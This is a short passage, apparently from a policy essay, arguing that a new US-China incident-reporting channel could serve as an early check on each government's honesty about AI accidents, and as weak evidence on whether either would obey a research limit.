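The new incident channel could provide a modest early test of each government's honesty. Each will sometimes learn of an accident in the other country from its own intelligence or the press, and can compare that with what the other government reports. Concealed accidents would be a strong reason not to rely on a limit on research, though honest reports would not prove that China or the United States would obey one.
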